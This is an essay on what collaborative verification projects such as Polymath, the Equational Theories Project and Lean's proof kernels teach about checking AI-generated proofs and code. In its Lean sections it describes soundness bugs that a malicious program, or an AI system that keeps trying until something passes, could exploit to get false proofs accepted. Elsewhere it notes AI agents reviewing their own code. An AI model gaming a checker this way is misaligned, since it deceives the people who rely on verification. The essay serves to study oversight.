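# What mass collaborative verification projects teach about overseeing AI-generated work

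## Why checking, more than producing, limits the use of AI-generated work

Mass collaborative verification projects accept work from large numbers of people who mostly do not know one another, and must then find the errors in it. Wikipedia is the best known. Others include open-source software such as the Linux kernel, shared libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Several had been running for years before AI could contribute anything useful, and each had to work out, often by trial and error, how much to trust work from strangers.

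The experience of mass collaborative verification projects is relevant to AI because AI has reduced the effort of producing work that still has to be checked. A single prompt can now produce a proof, a software change or a research paper that used to take a skilled person days or months. Deciding whether it is right, and whether anyone should rely on it, still takes people who understand the subject, and their number grows only as fast as people learn. Where a mistake would matter, the amount of AI-generated work people can use depends on how much of it they can check.

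### Basic terms

Verification means establishing whether a piece of work is correct, by any human or mechanical method. Examples include multiplying two claimed factors to see whether they give the original number and reading a proof line by line. Review means a person or a model judging whether a project should accept the work. It covers fit and quality as well as correctness, so a reviewer may reject a correct proof because the project's library already has a more general one.

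A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the kernel, does the final checking. It can handle very long proofs. The Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, lists a proof of 1.2 million lines in its chronicle for July 2026.

A formal statement is a theorem's claim written in the language of a proof assistant. In Lean, the claim that there are infinitely many primes can take the form `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, meaning that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. Statement fidelity is the match between a formal statement and its informal description. Deleting `n ≤ p ∧` makes the statement trivial, since p = 2 then satisfies it for every n. Lean's kernel would accept a very short proof, and a reader who looked only at the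 theorem's title would think it proved that there are infinitely many primes.

Contributions to software and to libraries of formal proofs usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared repository. A small one might correct a wrong query result and add a test for it. Maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse these changes. Andrew Lamb, for instance, reviews pull requests for Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for database queries. The project uses continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. DataFusion's CI jobs once started within a minute or two, but *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes days in the autumn when they waited more than seven hours behind a flood of AI-generated pull requests.

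### Production has outrun checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI estimated that each result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). A careful referee would expect to spend longer than three hours on one difficult paper. OpenAI also warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, and it left largely to other people the work of finding them.

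DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". Nearly fifty years earlier, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it, and that their attention for this is strictly limited. The complaint is too strong for manuscripts that come with a formal proof, because readers don't have to check the steps. It is harder to dismiss for everything else that takes a reader's attention, starting with deciding whether the theorem is worth understanding.

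The pressure extends beyond one company's release. The number of mathematics papers posted to arXiv, the main preprint server, rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, points out that the number of qualified referees has not grown comparably and expects a further strain on them. Mathematicians referee papers partly because others referee theirs, but editors will not want to call on people known mainly for producing AI-generated papers, so the extra submissions will go to experts who did not cause the increase.

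For code, the most detailed figures come from one mid-sized software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review, as these shares of all pull requests show:

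| Pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a review containing a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues found that merged changes were reverted no more often than before, and read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The revert rate is a coarse signal, though, because a change can be badly designed, or wrong in a way that nobody notices for a year, without being reverted.

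Reviewers responded differently in a much broader study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms. It estimated that AI coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. The extra work was held up in review, where changes took longer, drew more comments and went back for revision more often. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports from a later version of the same paper that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, with no significant change in bug reports. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which suggests that hiring is a slow remedy because new reviewers must first learn the system.

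When their workload rose, reviewers read more closely in one study and approved more with little scrutiny in the other. The target may explain some of this difference, since the company that wanted to double its output counted merged pull requests, and quick approvals help raise that count. In both studies, the strain fell on review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, gives similar evidence. It found that AI tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180% and actual releases by 30%.

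AI can do the checking too, and to some extent it already does. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports on counterexamples to claims in posted papers. About 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 had a central claim that needed reworking, compared with two of 137 from August and September. Colleagues had told Gehrunger that they now run drafts through a model before posting, which is consistent with the drop, though two papers are little evidence of a trend. In software, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Hard-pressed teams may be more likely to use AI review, so the result does not mean it is useless, but it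 does count against the idea that AI review is enough by itself.

### What a machine can settle

A machine can check a formal proof completely. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) takes this about as far as anyone has. One researcher with consumer AI subscriptions spent five weeks directing a small group of agents, whose work ranged from application code down to a processor design that was sent for manufacture. The paper reports that no person reviewed the proofs and no incorrect proof entered the record, while the log of caught errors grew to more than 250. The researcher focused on the statements and the designs.

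Those are also the places where a kernel gives no protection. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct in Ada/SPARK, a language built for machine-checked proof. Some defects survived, including an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a key derivation that passed every proof obligation with its parts transposed. The prover had confirmed that the code matched its specification, but the specification was wrong or too weak. Catching such defects required test data, trials against other working implementations and people reading the specifications. *EconCSLib* (2026), on an AI-written Lean library for economics, leaves open how far a person must check the translation from a paper into formal statements. Its agents sometimes wrote long stretches of proof to get around an assumption a source paper had left implicit.

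Machines can only partly check code, even when it has tests. Tests show whether a program behaves as expected on the inputs somebody thought to try, but not whether the change was a good idea. Lamb still sees plenty of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. In one case, a series of contributors patched DataFusion's handling of subqueries (queries nested inside other queries), each adding a special case for one new query. Each patch led to more bugs that produced wrong results, until the maintainers stopped accepting such patches and started on a general design.

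Checking an encyclopedia article depends almost entirely on judgement. Checking a sentence means opening the cited source, seeing whether it supports the sentence, and deciding whether the source is credible. For an empirical finding, a computer can rerun the analysis and confirm that the published numbers follow from the data, but this does not show whether the data measure what the paper claims or whether the effect would appear again in a new sample. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose also depends on readers' judgement until somebody formalises it.

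A single contribution often needs more than one of these checks. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents maintain. Lean's kernel guarantees the proofs, but admission to the archive also depends on whether each formal statement matches the result that the contributor advertises. Mathlib, Lean's main library, also requires strict human review, which Ilin blames for the library's only linear growth.

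### Four questions for every project

Projects as different as the Linux kernel and Community Notes can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what the check covers, who or what carries it out, how much effort it takes compared with producing the work, and which errors it misses.

Coverage comes first because even a perfect check can test the wrong thing, as with the proofs of wrong specifications. Who or what does the checking also matters, because proof kernels, volunteers and language models fail in different ways and run short at different rates.

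*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares two costs for each task i in an economy: c_A(i), the cost of having an AI agent do the task, and c_H(i), the cost of having a human expert verify the outcome. AI takes over the task when c_A(i) < w, where w is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Verification is affordable when c_H(i) < B, where B is the most that anyone would pay for it. Cheaper AI lowers c_A but may leave c_H unchanged. More tasks then meet the first condition but not the second, so AI does more work that is too expensive to check. In these terms, a kernel is valuable because it also lowers the cost of verification, at least for the steps of a proof.

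The errors that get through are the hardest of the four to find out about. Projects keep records of the errors they catch, but the evidence for those they miss is usually indirect and comes from later corrections, reverted changes, or an outside audit of a sample.

### Where human contributors are a poor model for AI ones

Most of these projects developed their methods on people, and those methods rely on facts about people that do not carry over to AI.

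The most obvious differences are volume and speed. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Contributions have also grown larger. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that over a year, lines of code per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell.

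Writing a working change also used to tell a maintainer something about its author. Anyone who had learned the language, the codebase and the project's habits had shown commitment, and Lamb felt that the project owed them a review. That work was a barrier to entry, meaning the effort, identity or reputation a project demands before anyone reviews a contribution, and nobody had to set it. Contributors can now get past it with a short prompt. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion among people who work on the programming language Mojo, one participant observed that AI had reduced the effort of submitting far more than the effort of reviewing. Another attributed the problem to contributors who have nothing to lose if their work is bad. A model has no reputation at stake, and the person running it may be using an account they can abandon. This also weakens the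 case for patient feedback. Reviewing a colleague's code builds an understanding that is useful later, but ezyang (2026) remarks in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a relationship with a one-off contributor is worth the effort.

Reviewers have also long taken careless presentation as a warning of careless thought, but AI output is fluent whether or not it is right. One engineering leader told LeadDev, a trade publication, that its bugs are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional". In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of those who answered about both human and AI authors said they scrutinise non-trivial logic more strictly when AI wrote it. Reviewers also relied less on trust in the author and on the author's explanations for AI-written work.

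The least visible difference between volunteer crowds and AI reviewers is how often the checkers miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss one defect in ten and their misses are independent, one defect in a hundred gets past both. If the two are copies of one model and miss the same defects, one in ten still gets through. People share blind spots too, but volunteers with different training have fewer in common than a thousand copies of a single system do. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, but the conditions for it are common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a seller of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

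Projects can ask more of AI-assisted contributors because rewriting takes them very little effort, whereas volunteers drift away when maintainers ask too much of them. DataFusion's reviewers kept sending back one pull request of more than 1,200 lines until it had shrunk to 191 lines that made the change in behaviour easy to see. A reviewer also had to read the code again in every round.

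## Polymath: many mathematicians reading one argument

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked on a blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public, each contributing a little. The first attempt, Polymath1, began on 1 February, and more than a dozen projects in the same format followed. Neither Polymath1 nor Polymath8, the best documented of them, used a proof assistant. Computers did some of the numerical work, but most steps were checked only by another mathematician reading them, often within hours.

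### How Polymath1 worked

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Roughly, any set of cells that fills a fixed share of the grid, however small, must contain a complete line once the grid has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but the proof used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

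Mathematicians usually share an idea only once they believe it works. Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, describes how Gowers's ground rules discouraged this. Participants were not to go away and do calculations on paper, and Gowers hoped for short comments with one thought in each. A reader can refute such a thought quickly, before anyone has built on it.

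Keeping track of the discussion was harder, because more than twenty comments came in each day and the blog listed them by time rather than by subject. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer to specific ones. When the discussion outgrew a single thread, Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, divided it between their two blogs and started each new thread at an unused multiple of 100, so that no number appeared twice. Participants wrote summaries of long exchanges. Michael Nielsen, whose ideas about online science had prompted the experiment, set up a wiki for background material.

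The mathematicians had a convincing outline of a proof within six weeks. Writing it up took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in Polymath8. The argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, as Scientific American's *Project Polymath* explains, and somebody had to collect it.

By late March Nielsen had counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments and 23 notable mathematical contributors. Scientific American reported that just six of them, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work, and called the project a bit of a disappointment in that respect. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, likewise found that a small share of users wrote most of the content, although nearly all users contributed something influential. But comment counts are a poor measure of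 reading, since someone who follows a thread for a week and finds one mistake leaves only one comment.

### Catching errors in Polymath8

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70,000,000. No one had proved this for any fixed number before, and it was a step towards the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest possible bound, and a week later other people began to lower it.

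On 4 June Tao (2013) proposed a Polymath project to lower the bound further and to understand and clarify Zhang's argument. Trying to lower the bound gave people a reason to study the argument. The earliest improvements needed only the first two pages of Zhang's paper, but larger ones required finding out where the numbers on those pages came from. By the second week of June, a couple of participants had finished reading the whole paper.

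The argument starts with an estimate of how evenly primes fall into arithmetic progressions. A sieve, a method for picking out likely primes, turns that estimate into a number k₀, which then gives a bound through admissible sets. A set of whole numbers is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one possible remainder when divided by p. For example, {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} is not because its members leave all three remainders when divided by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

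The sieve shows that every admissible set of k₀ numbers has infinitely many shifted copies containing at least two primes. Those primes differ by at most the width of the set, so the narrowest known admissible set of k₀ numbers gives the bound. For k₀ = 632, that set's width is 4,680.

A computer can check a proposed admissible set almost at once, because only primes up to k₀ matter. It made no difference who had found the set, and several of the people competing to find narrower ones used pseudonyms. By late June an online database recorded the best known set for each k₀ up to 5,000. The estimates about primes, however, ran to many pages, and somebody had to follow the reasoning to find a mistake.

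Tao compared the organisation to a factory production line. Five loosely connected groups worked on different parts of the argument. When one group improved an estimate, the next used it to get a better k₀, and another used that k₀ to get a better bound. For several weeks the numbers improved daily. The work moved so fast that people often built on results nobody had fully checked.

### The public table of bounds

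The participants dealt with this in a table on the project's wiki page, Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes*. Beside each value stood the name of whoever had supplied it. A question mark meant that the value was unconfirmed or conditional, and a double question mark that it was only the theoretical limit of an approach. Participants struck through values that relied on a computation they had since retracted, and put in bold the best unconditional bound in which they had high confidence. Some of the values of k₀ from June 2013 had eventful histories:

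| Entered | k₀ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 34,429 | Participants had neglected an error term, then confirmed that it was small enough |
| 7 June | 26,024 | They retracted many results because of flaws in a preprint, and confirmed this value the next day |
| 10 June | 23,283 | They found a problem in the computation on 11 June and had a value that avoided it, 22,949, on 12 June |
| 18 June | 5,453 | Typing errors in an estimate put it in doubt, but other refinements made up the loss |

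The preprint was by János Pintz, who had gone through Zhang's paper improving the numerical constants. Readers found that an exponent of 3a/2 should have been −5a/2, which affected the numbers in the rest of the preprint. They also questioned a step that Pintz had presented as an easy calculation. The step depended on an estimate in an earlier paper by Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz, and that estimate appeared unjustified too. A referee who read only the new preprint could easily have missed the problem with the estimate. Pintz corrected the errors in both papers in later versions.

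The table also gives some idea of who confirmed the estimates. On 15 June it listed a new estimate, with a question mark, beside Tao's name. The next day it listed the same estimate without the question mark, beside the name v08ltu. The same thing happened with another of Tao's estimates on 20 and 21 June. Tao is one of the world's best-known mathematicians, but these estimates seem to have stayed provisional until a pseudonymous participant checked them.

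Some values were never confirmed and kept their question marks. *Down to 285278* (2013) reported on 9 June that everyone was waiting for confirmation of k₀ = 10,719, which would have cut the bound from 285,278 to 108,514. The confirmation did not come, and three days later the bound was 249,180. The legend did not specify how many readers had to agree before a question mark was removed, and one competent person's agreement may sometimes have been enough. This was a reasonable standard for deciding what to try next, since others would probably find any mistake as they used the result.

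To publish the result, the participants divided the paper into sections and wrote them in parallel. They were surprised that it came to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's. By 21 October they had proofread every section that the main bounds depended on at least twice. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, then checked the whole text line by line and recalculated every numerical constant from scratch. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake, and the referees, who were also very thorough, found a few more. These mistakes are the best evidence of what the open process missed, and none of them changed the bound of 4,680.

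Before the paper was finished, James Maynard found a simpler sieve that gave a bound of 600, and Tao had independently reached similar conclusions. Maynard joined the project for a second phase, which reached 246 in 2014. The proof of 246 does not need the new estimates about primes that had been the hardest part of the first paper. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* describes how the company Axiom Math formalised this proof in 2026. The formalisation confirmed the bound, which mathematicians had accepted for twelve years on the basis of human reading.

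### Deolalikar's claimed proof

The Polymath8 readers began with a correct paper that a leading journal had already refereed. Three years earlier, they had tested the same format on an incorrect paper. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent several experts a manuscript of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to prove that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. Whether the two classes are the same is the central open question of theoretical computer science.

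Experts receive many such claims and ignore nearly all of them. They spent time on this one partly because Deolalikar was a working researcher who drew on serious results from several fields. Stephen Cook, who had first posed the problem, had also called it a relatively serious claim in an email that soon circulated. Discussion centered on the blog of Richard Lipton, who had co-written the argument that proof depends on a social process. On 10 August participants opened a page on the Polymath wiki to collect readers' findings.

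Deolalikar's manuscript combined mathematical logic with the statistical physics of random problems, and few people knew both. Specialists checked the parts they understood. Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic it used, found a serious gap in that part, and Lipton published Immerman's objections on 12 August, within a week of the manuscript first circulating.

Other readers found a way to test the argument without following all of it. Deolalikar had reasoned from the fact that solutions to a type of hard problem form widely separated clusters. But the solutions of some random systems of linear equations cluster similarly, and computers can solve those systems efficiently. An argument that relied on clustering alone would therefore imply that these easy systems are hard, so it had to contain an error even if nobody had yet found the faulty line. Participants in the Polymath retrospective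 recall a strong consensus that the errors were unlikely to be fixable.

### Interested experts and a few leaders

Both episodes concerned famous problems, and experts joined without anyone assigning them. Several other Polymath projects began with great activity but stalled when their first ideas ran into obstacles and too little attention remained to sustain them. Niki Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the original project had been "a bit of a perfect storm", because it came when people were experimenting with new ways of working together online.

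Work posted on an open page may go unchecked. In April, Kalai (2026) posted plans on the Polymath blog for combining AI with Polymath projects. The only comment on the post was an abstract announcing that a program had made the Riemann hypothesis obsolete, with certification from Lean, and nobody had replied to it. In July 2013, during Polymath8, the administrators of the Polymath wiki closed it to new accounts after a flood of spam and asked would-be contributors to email them.

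Even when experts took part, a few people still had to make sense of what they wrote. Barany found that Polymath1 relied largely on constant comments from Gowers and Tao to separate useful ideas from the rest. In Polymath8, Tao wrote most of the expository posts that let others follow the argument, and he shelved another research project because Polymath8 took up several months. Kowalski doubted that the method would be safe without such a person. He thought a long paper could have serious problems with correctness if authors in a loose organisation wrote its sections independently and none of them had mastered every part.

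It is hard to see how Polymath's method could be used to check many claims at once. Tao put the number of active participants in Polymath8 at perhaps a dozen or two. At a dozen readers each, the 372 groups of results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 would need about 4,500 mathematicians. The true number would be lower, because Polymath8's participants were improving the work as well as checking it, and one person can read several papers. But even a tenth of that number would be difficult to find, and most of the results would have no one like Tao to lead the checking. Readers on the Erdős problems website check AI proofs in an open forum, but those problems already have a following.

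### When AI companies took up the same problem

The bound of 246 stood until 31 August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann, working without AI, lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026). Within days, AI companies announced lower bounds. According to 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Axiom Math announced 212 on 3 September, Anthropic announced 188 soon afterwards, and OpenAI's Weijie Su announced 186 on 4 September. Su, a statistician, said that number theorists should make the final judgement on the technical details. Another manuscript dated 4 September, *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), names GPT-6 Astra as its author.

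The summer of 2013 also began as a race. In *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, 梦晨 (2026) reports Tao's recollection that time pressure had led authors to cut corners in explaining and verifying their work, and that Tao proposed Polymath8 to turn competition into collaboration. The project combined many small improvements that might otherwise have become separate papers, each needing its own readers.

In 2026, such improvements did appear as separate papers. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) improved Polymath8's bounds for groups of three or more primes. Lewulis learned of a preprint with similar results only when the work was well advanced, and a third preprint soon gave stronger bounds than either. Specialists now have to work out for themselves how such results fit together, whereas in 2013 Polymath8 did this for everyone through its production line and table.

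AI may also make people less willing to work in the open. 梦晨 reports that Stadlmann had been refining a stronger result, and posted the paper after hearing that OpenAI was about to release its own. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, and that this may discourage people from sharing promising directions. Polymath asked participants to share such directions before they had worked them out.

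### Stretching the leaders' time

Good summaries and smaller tasks let a few leaders handle more. Gergely Harcos, whose own research lay elsewhere, caught up through Tao's posts and then acted as what he called an early referee. Wouter Castryck joined the search for narrow admissible sets without first learning the rest of the proof. Participants also wrote short programs that converted a new estimate into a new k₀, so nobody had to redo the calculation by hand. Tao noticed afterwards that no one had needed to absorb all 163 pages during the research.

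This worked best where others could check a contributor's result without understanding how it was found, as with the admissible sets. Elsewhere it left the leaders more work at the end. Castryck admitted that he had not understood every detail of a paper that bore the group's collective name, and Kowalski had to read it line by line to establish that the parts fitted together.

Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes the same limit from Tao's perspective. Every additional participant might contribute a mistake, and the only safeguard was a moderator who carefully checked all the work. Tao came to think that large collaborations would need a computer to do that checking, and in the Equational Theories Project a proof assistant did it.

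## The Equational Theories Project: accepting proofs from strangers

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test ways for a large group to do new mathematics with machine help. The goal was to settle more than 22 million questions, far too many for moderators to check as they had in Polymath, so contributors had to submit their results in Lean. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than fifty people took part, many of them strangers to one another, and that they completed the main task on 14 April 2025.

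### Twenty-two million small questions

The questions concern a set with one operation, written ⋄, which takes two elements and returns an element of the same set. The operation need not obey the usual rules of arithmetic. A law is an equation that holds whichever elements replace its variables. For example, the commutative law is x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and the associative law is x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

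One of them is whether the associative law implies the commutative law. A counterexample is the set {0, 1} with the operation x ⋄ y = x, which always returns its first input. Both sides of the associative law then equal x, as anyone can confirm by trying all eight choices of x, y and z. But 0 ⋄ 1 = 0 and 1 ⋄ 0 = 1, so the commutative law fails and the implication is false. The check takes about a dozen evaluations and doesn't depend on who found the counterexample or how.

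One counterexample can also refute many implications. Under the operation x ◇ y = x, every expression equals its leftmost variable, so a law holds exactly when its two sides start with the same variable. The operation therefore refutes every implication from a law that holds under it to one that doesn't. Participants tried all operations on sets of up to four elements and found that 524 of them were enough to refute 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

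Proving that an implication is true means deriving the second law from the first by repeated substitution. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for such derivations, did this very quickly. The slowest work was disproving perhaps two dozen false implications for which people had to invent delicate counterexamples. The hardest took several months, and several contributors wrote its Lean proof, which runs to just over 4,000 lines.

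### From a posted task to a merged proof

In an earlier Lean project, Tao had posted lists of tasks on the Lean community's chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. The Equational Theories Project automated most of this. Organisers posted a task, often after a discussion on the forum. A contributor claimed it by leaving a comment, and a script made sure only one person held it at a time. The contributor then submitted a pull request or gave it up so somebody else could claim it.

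For each pull request, CI compiled the project and ran additional proof checkers, and people reviewed the code. Changes that passed went into the main repository. Contributors did not need credentials or a reputation to have their work accepted. A wrong proof failed to compile, so it used some computer time but little of an expert's attention. Other large projects have since adopted the system, including one to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

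Maintainers still had to review proofs that compiled, partly to replace steps that a later version of Lean or its libraries might break. They also had to judge definitions and repair the scripts. Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers, because thin review let through design choices that were hard to undo. For instance, contributors built a theory of free magmas (the most general structures of this kind) that Mathlib already had. Lean checked the proofs but could not detect the duplication, and by the time contributors noticed it, rewriting the code did not seem worthwhile.

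### Layers of trust in Lean

Contributors wrote in Lean's programming language, which includes commands that search for proofs and fill in steps. These commands can go wrong, and so can the outside tools that many contributors used. But Lean translates their output into a much simpler language, and the kernel checks the result. If a command or tool makes a mistake, Lean therefore normally rejects the proof instead of accepting a false theorem.

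There are still ways to get around the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each suited to a less trustworthy source than the one before:

| Check | What it catches | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the proof | Invalid steps and gaps in this theorem | The libraries it imports and any axioms they add |
| List the axioms | Skipped proofs and added assumptions anywhere in the chain | That no code bypassed the kernel |
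| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that code added without a check | The kernel and the format of the stored files |
| Compare with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code and a bug in one kernel | The trusted statement, and that no bug affects every kernel |

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and three are standard. An author can skip a proof by writing `sorry` in its place, but `sorry` then appears as an extra axiom in the list of axioms the result depends on. The Equational Theories Project allowed only a small trusted set of axioms and replayed its proofs. It also banned a command that would have made proofs depend on Lean's compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

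The project also used lean4lean, a separate checker for Lean proofs. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that it runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own kernel and can check all of Mathlib. Because the checker is written in Lean, its author can prove things about it. Carneiro (2026) reports that this work has exposed one soundness bug, a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

Lean's developers fixed two more soundness bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and the strictest check in the table already protected against it. The other was more serious because a malicious program could exploit it even under that check, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, passed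 both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

Nanoda had a bug unrelated to the kernel's, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker adds a lot of protection against accidental errors, because a proof will very rarely run into two unrelated bugs by chance. It adds less against a person or an AI system that keeps trying things until something passes. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest check for both.

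Adding more checkers helps, but less than one would expect from their number. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. Only 15, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 of its invalid proofs. Six of the other entries accepted the same invalid proof.

### What stayed outside Lean

People still have to judge whether a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Its guidelines therefore require an expert to confirm the match, unless the statement is already in Mathlib.

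In the Equational Theories Project, learning what the formal statements meant took unusually little reading. The central definition is only a set with an operation, and one command produced the formal version of each law from its equation. Anyone who had checked the definition, the command and the list of equations knew what all 22 million statements meant.

Lean did not check all 22 million answers individually, because compiling that many theorems would have taken too long. Contributors formalised 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, about 2.7% of the total, and programs outside Lean worked out the rest. They used two rules:

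- **Transitivity:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. This also yields refutations. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B cannot imply C.
- **Duality:** swapping the two inputs of the operation throughout both laws does not change whether one implies the other.

Nobody verified these programs formally, although Bolan and colleagues think participants could in principle prove the whole graph of implications inside Lean. The risk seems small because the rules are simple and a sceptic could write another program to apply them and compare the answers. The CI scripts that ran Lean and the tools that found open questions for people to work on were also unverified. A simple indexing error in one of those tools could have produced many spurious conjectures and wasted contributors' time, even though every proof in the repository was correct.

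### Informal proofs and accurate guesses

Contributors often wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose before anyone formalised it. Bolan and colleagues report that formalisation exposed non-trivial errors in many of these informal proofs, but they do not give a count, so the error rate is unknown. The contributors were working in good faith, in public, on problems that did not need advanced mathematics, yet their proofs still had to be checked before anyone could rely on them.

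Predictions were accurate but could not replace proof. Participants trained a small neural network on 60% of the pairs of laws, and it gave the right answer for 99.7% of the pairs held back for testing. At that rate, it would give about 66,000 wrong answers across the whole graph, six times the number of implications that contributors had to prove directly, with nothing to show which answers were wrong. Errors would also spread through transitivity, since anyone who believed a false "A implies B" would conclude that A implies everything B implies.

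Such a network is more useful for deciding what to try first. Even when participants trained it on one pair in a thousand, it was right 92.2% of the time. Bolan and colleagues suggest using it on laws that use the operation five times, so that automated provers can try the more likely answer first. A wrong prediction would then waste computer time without putting an error into the results.

Language models played only a small part in the project, which took place before they were good at this kind of mathematics. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law. Contributors verified the guess formally, and it settled every implication from that law. ChatGPT's frequent errors did not matter because nobody had to rely on its output without checking it.

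### A pseudonymous proof in the Busy Beaver Challenge

Shortly before Tao's project began, a group of mostly amateurs finished a similar one. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a small table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found such a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other such machine takes more steps before halting. The group had to show that each of 181,385,789 machines either halts within that many steps or never halts.

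An earlier attempt shows why checking was difficult. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said settled all but 43 of the machines. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and other people struggled to check its results.

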